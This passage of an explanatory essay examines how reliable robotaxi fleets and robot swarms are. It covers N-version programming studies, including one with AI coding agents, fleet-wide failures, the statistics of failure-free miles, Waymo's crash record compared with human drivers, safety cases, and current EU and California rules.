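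The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But there were 1,255 tests in which at least two programs failed together, including two in which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact mathematics, but it does when a computer rounds its numbers. Programs from different universities failed together, so shared teaching can't fully explain the result. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

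The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. They later accused some of the method's supporters of misrepresenting their work, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail.

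### The case for imperfect diversity

Later researchers defended diversity without claiming that versions fail independently. Littlewood and Miller argued that developing versions by deliberately different methods may make a system more dependable. Hatton argued that several versions can be worth having even if they share some faults.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by giving the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced up to 69 programs, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed in 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the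 language did not prevent such shared mistakes.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. In a million tests, the average program failed 387 times and the average group failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

Much of this improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so groups of three had a much smaller advantage over them. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, so anyone who could identify one of them would do better using it than the average group. Voting is therefore most useful as protection against one very bad program that has passed its tests.

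With a fixed budget, writing several versions of a program leaves less time to check each one. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises Sha's 2001 article on this choice. Sha argues that dividing the effort can make a system more or less reliable, and that a simple, dependable core matters more than how diverse the versions are.

### Diversity in machines that move

Voting is harder for a moving machine because there may be several good answers. If one program steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, both may be safe, but averaging their outputs would steer the machine into the obstacle. Designers can avoid this by having the programs vote on facts, such as whether an obstacle is there, or by comparing the programs only to detect disagreement.

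Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that detect disagreement between two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much for too long. Swedish railways turned the signals red when their two programs disagreed. Both systems had an acceptable fallback, because the aircraft could land without the system and the trains could wait. A robotaxi on a ring road may not have one that is equally safe.

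Different hardware can help in the same way. A car with radar as a backup sensor can still detect obstacles if someone deceives its lidar. Copies of the same part are more likely to fail together from a single cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system with two spares.

Different machines in a fleet can run different software without having to vote on their outputs. If half of 4,000 cars use one driving program and half use another, a fatal bug in only one program leaves the other 2,000 cars running. Some bugs may appear in both programs, but losing half the fleet is usually better than losing all of it. However, the operator has to write and test every improvement twice, and an attacker who needs to control only one car can look for a flaw in either program.

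### Where the measures conflict

A monitor protects best if nothing can change it. Sha suggested building the simple controller directly into a chip, which would make it immune to faults in the operating system. This would also make it harder for both attackers and the maker to alter, so a flaw in the monitor itself would leave every machine exposed for longer. One compromise is to let the maker update the monitor only while the machine is parked and connected to trusted equipment, but updating thousands of machines this way could take weeks.

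Local independence can also conflict with central oversight. A car that makes its own decisions can reach the roadside without a radio link, but it can't detect that fifty others are heading for the same stretch. A central service could send them to different places, but the whole fleet would then depend on it. The car has to make any decision that can't wait a few seconds, but the service may make less urgent ones, such as which district to avoid.

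Swarms can combine central control with self-organization. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, had flying and ground robots form temporary hierarchies, each with one robot as its "brain". Sensor information passes up from robot to robot, and instructions pass down. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it, and the groups can split and merge as the task requires. They demonstrated this with real robots and in simulations of up to 250 robots. A brain controlled by an attacker would be more dangerous than one that had failed, though, because the other robots might keep following its instructions.

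An operator can limit that danger by restricting what central commands can do. For example, the centre might be allowed to slow cars down or keep them out of an area, but never to override their collision avoidance. A false command could still halt the service, but it couldn't direct a car into someone.

Authentication and availability conflict most when a machine loses its connection. The Technology Innovation Institute says each system should "fail safely and securely", but these aims can require opposite responses. Suppose a robotaxi without a connection is blocking a fire engine. If the car accepts commands only after a server has approved them, firefighters can't drive it out of the way, but if it accepts commands from anyone, a thief can drive it away.

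The operator could give emergency crews digital passes that the car can check without a connection. Each pass would need to expire, because an offline car can't receive a warning that a pass has been stolen. A thief could use a 15-minute pass only briefly, but it would also stop working early in a long blackout if crews couldn't renew it. A 24-hour pass would last through most blackouts, but a thief could use it for up to a day. The operator can reduce the harm by letting the pass move a car only at walking pace and for a short distance. Crews could still clear a lane for a fire engine, but someone with a stolen pass could also move a car into the lane and block it.

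## How can anyone show that a fleet is reliable enough?

Even after an operator adds monitors, rolls out updates in stages and separates its services, it still has to convince regulators and the public that the fleet is reliable enough. The most obvious way is to drive the fleet a long distance and count what goes wrong.

### What failure-free miles can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a certain event, such as a death. The true rate may still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If the rate is r per mile and the miles are independent, the chance of no event in n miles is

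(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence, a statistician rules out every rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the one for which e^(−rn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rn = 2.996, so the upper limit is

r ≈ 3/n

A fleet with three million clean miles can therefore claim a rate below one event per million miles, but nothing better.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, and they would have to do it without a death. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with three deaths it becomes 7.8.

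Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20%. At the human death rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't prove a car's safety before its release, at least for deaths and injuries.

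Critics have disputed details of the report. The blog Driverless Future argued that it should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, and put the figure at 291 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and others had used the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula for zero failures.

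Waymo has since driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives the American death rate in 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles, so the distance needed is now 250 million miles. If nobody had died in a crash involving Waymo's cars, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the human rate. A single death would raise the limit to 1.7. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

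### Why more miles reveal little about shared failures

The 3/n rule assumes that every mile is a trial under the same conditions, but each software update changes those conditions. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too few for reliable statistics and that researchers have long pooled data this way for other safety technologies. If a fleet drives five million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks, each release collects 30 million miles. That is enough to show a death rate below 10 per 100 million miles, which is about eight times the human rate. The pooled figure is an average over past releases, and the newest one could be worse.

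A shared cause undermines the rule more seriously. A million miles under one software version and a normal power supply provide almost no evidence about a citywide blackout, because no car encountered one. The relevant number is how many blackouts the fleet has been through. If it has handled n of them without a jam, the 95% limit on the chance of a jam in the next one is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After two blackouts, the limit is 78%. To bring it below 5%, the fleet would have to handle 59 blackouts in a row while staying roughly its present size.

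Adding cars does not solve this problem. A fleet of 4,000 cars drives ten times as many miles as a fleet of 400, but each has only 365 days a year on which the whole fleet could fail. After a year without such a failure, the limit on the failure rate is about 3/365 per day for either fleet, which still allows three failures a year.

Even a weak connection between cars reduces what their miles are worth. Suppose researchers record which of m cars get stuck on a given day, and the correlation between any two cars is ρ. Statisticians estimate that the m cars provide only as much information as

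m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.01, 1,000 cars count as about 91, and 10,000 cars count as about 99. No fleet, however large, would count as more than 100.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are common enough that the miles driven provide useful evidence about them. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo applies the same methods on its website to the 271.3 million miles, but these newer figures have not been peer-reviewed.

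| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. With three crashes, the upper limit on the crash rate is 7.8 divided by the number of miles, or about 0.03 per million miles. Even that limit is only a seventh of the human rate, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

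The comparison group is all passenger-vehicle drivers on ordinary streets in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusted the human injury-crash rate upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller but still large, at about 74%.

Waymo employees did this research, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police.

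The 68% reduction depends on judgement. The researchers read reports of 736 crashes from several companies and decided that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, while human drivers would have had about 200. If the researchers had judged twice as many Waymo crashes worth reporting, the reduction would have been only 36%. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's result may reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes count.

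### Is the average driver the right standard?

Streetsblog USA also calls the human standard "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many drive older cars without automatic braking. A comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly answers this objection. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo says it can't calculate a similar crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

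Waymo's crash statistics also provide no reassurance about freeways, where some of its cars recently entered closed lanes. The human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare.

Outsiders know even less about other companies. The federal order on crash reports does not require companies to report mileage, and Scanlon and colleagues know of no company except Waymo that has published it in enough detail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage by comparing the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. This method covers every company that files reports, but it can't measure how often their cars crash. IIHS considers the present system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

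The evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes on city streets is strong, because two groups with different methods reached nearly the same result. This evidence applies only to Waymo, on the roads where its cars drove.

### A fleet can crash rarely and still fail as a group

Waymo's statistics include a crash when somebody drives into a stopped robotaxi, but not the harm the stopped car does by blocking the road. They would not include the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the San Francisco blackout. Police reported no injuries when about 100 cars stopped in Wuhan one evening, so the incident might not have changed Baidu's injury rate.

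Two fleets can have the same crash rate and the same average reliability but fail in very different ways. Suppose both have 4,000 cars, and each car is stuck for an average of one hour in every 1,000. In the first fleet, cars get stuck independently. About four are stuck at any moment, and the chance that more than 15 are is about 1 in 200,000. In the second fleet, all 4,000 cars get stuck together for an hour about every six weeks. Crews could easily deal with the first fleet's failures but not the second's.

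To tell these fleets apart, a regulator needs to know how many cars were stuck at the same time, where they were and how long it took to clear them, none of which can be worked out from the number of crashes per mile.

### Testing for events that have not happened yet

Engineers can create rare conditions instead of waiting for them. In a simulation, they can repeat a blackout thousands of times with different fleet sizes and numbers of remote staff. They can also replay old crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

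Some simulations also estimate crash rates. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs and found one crash per 240 miles, compared with one per 540,000 miles for human drivers. But the simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the test left out sensor errors. The result also depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaved. And a simulation can't reveal an interaction that its designers left out, such as one between stopped cars and busy remote assistants.

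Kuhn therefore wants engineers to use combinatorics to measure how well their test conditions cover the real ones. Twenty conditions that are each present or absent, such as rain or a lost link, have more than a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two conditions. These tests could still miss a failure that needs three or four conditions together, such as dark signals, a large fleet, cautious software and too few staff.

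In fault injection, engineers break something on purpose and watch what happens. Bjerknes and Winfield, for example, disabled robots that were moving toward a beacon. A robotaxi company could cut the links of fifty cars at once on a closed site, or overload its support desk during an exercise. Such tests show how a fleet responds to a fault that somebody thought of, but not how often the fault will occur.

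Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system always meets a precise requirement. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone can't provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. One common technique, model checking, has a computer examine every state the model can reach, so it can find a fatal sequence of events that no tester would have tried. However, if one robot has ten possible states, ten robots have ten billion combined states, so researchers usually have to simplify the model. The studies in the survey include swarms that search for objects, but also a group of only three robots carrying one load.

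A proof applies to the real machines only as far as its model matches them. For instance, the guarantee for Bansal and colleagues' obstacle monitor holds only while the lidar works. A guarantee can also fail if the model leaves out wet roads, worn motors or stolen keys.

Companies also hire attackers to find weaknesses a real opponent might use. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but the operator learns much less from a failed one, as the automated searches for flaws in drone swarms showed.

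Two teams that search for flaws independently can provide a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the flaws that are easier to find.

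### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides one large claim into smaller ones that particular tests can support. Suppose an operator claims that its fleet can lose its data connection without endangering traffic. It might argue as follows:

  1. A car without a link can reach the roadside. Engineers support this with a proof about the controller and with track tests in which they cut the link.
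  2. Few cars will choose the same stretch of road. A simulation of the whole fleet supports this.
  3. Crews can clear the remaining cars within half an hour. Exercises with the police and fire services support this.

Hired attackers can then try to break each claim, and experience on the road can show whether the predictions were right. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) presents crash statistics as this kind of check, and as one of several ways to build confidence in a safety case. Waymo says it tests every new release against acceptance criteria before deployment and has its process independently analysed. Its website does not give the criteria or the results, so readers can't check whether they cover failures of the whole fleet.

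A safety case can look stronger than it is. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, and each is 95% likely to be true, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are true. The claims may also share a hidden assumption. In the example above, an earthquake could cut the links and block the roads that the crews need, so the first and third claims might fail together.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which can make them less curious about what could go wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake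 after hundreds of millions of safe miles.

A sound argument can also go out of date. Asking a remote assistant to confirm a dark junction was a sensible precaution for a small fleet. A safety case for it should have stated the largest fleet that staff could answer in time, so that growing beyond that size would trigger a review.

### What current rules require

Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that adapt as evidence accumulates, because better tests will still leave some uncertainty. The main current and upcoming rules deal mostly with individual machines and their makers' procedures.

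| Rule | Machines covered | Dates | Does it address fleet-wide failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) | Mainly cars, vans, lorries and buses | In the EU, new types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 | Partly, through servers and monitoring |
| UN Regulation 156 (software updates) | Road vehicles that can receive updates | Same EU dates | Partly, through the update process |
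| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products, but not type-approved road vehicles | Reporting from September 2026, most duties from December 2027 | Partly, for security flaws |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including many mobile robots, but not ordinary road vehicles or aircraft | From January 2027 | Hardly |
| California's 2026 rules | Driverless road vehicles, now including heavy lorries | Adopted 28 April 2026, with duties phased in | Partly, during emergencies |

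Regulation 155 requires a vehicle maker to have a system for managing security risks, including risks from its servers, and to monitor attacks on vehicles already in use. Regulation 156 requires the maker to protect updates from tampering. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state. Neither regulation requires staged releases, so a faulty update that installs correctly could still reach every vehicle. The United States does not apply these regulations.

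The Cyber Resilience Act covers many robots that the UN regulations leave out, such as vacuum cleaners and robot dogs. It also covers the maker's cloud services when the product needs them to work, and DJI and Unitree had some of their worst flaws in such services. Makers have to provide security updates and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw. Robots already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from most of the duties unless somebody substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still applies. The act would help against a worm, but it was not written to address jams that happen without an attacker.

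The Machinery Regulation requires makers to protect safety software against accidental or deliberate corruption. An autonomous mobile machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it remotely, and the machine may not operate when this function is inactive. This rule is reasonable for one robot in a warehouse, but a network failure that disables the function across a fleet will stop every robot at once. China's draft standard for cars takes nearly the opposite approach to a lost connection.

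California's rules come closest to treating a fleet as a group. The California State Assembly's background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless cars in 2018. The rules set phased permits and minimum test distances, according to S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets*. Driving these distances can expose a bad driving system but does little to prove that a system is good. Even a million miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below 3 per million miles, which is not far below the human rate of 3.77 in Waymo's cities.

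The emergency provisions, in force since 1 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, address some of the problems in the blackout. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that companies must respond to calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. In December 2025, one person spent 53 minutes on the line to Waymo. To meet the new limit during a surge, a company needs hotline staff who aren't also answering requests for help from the cars.

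Police can also issue notices to a company when its car breaks a traffic law. Repeated or serious violations can lead to limits on the size of the fleet, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*. The state could therefore slow a fleet's growth, but only after the violations have happened. San Francisco's separate request for emergency plans that grow with the fleet is before the utilities commission.

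During an emergency, officials can now issue electronic geofencing orders to keep driverless cars out of an area. A single order can keep hundreds of cars off an evacuation route. But like Waymo's own tool for marking blackouts, an order can't reach a car that has no connection, and companies have to verify each order without delaying genuine ones.
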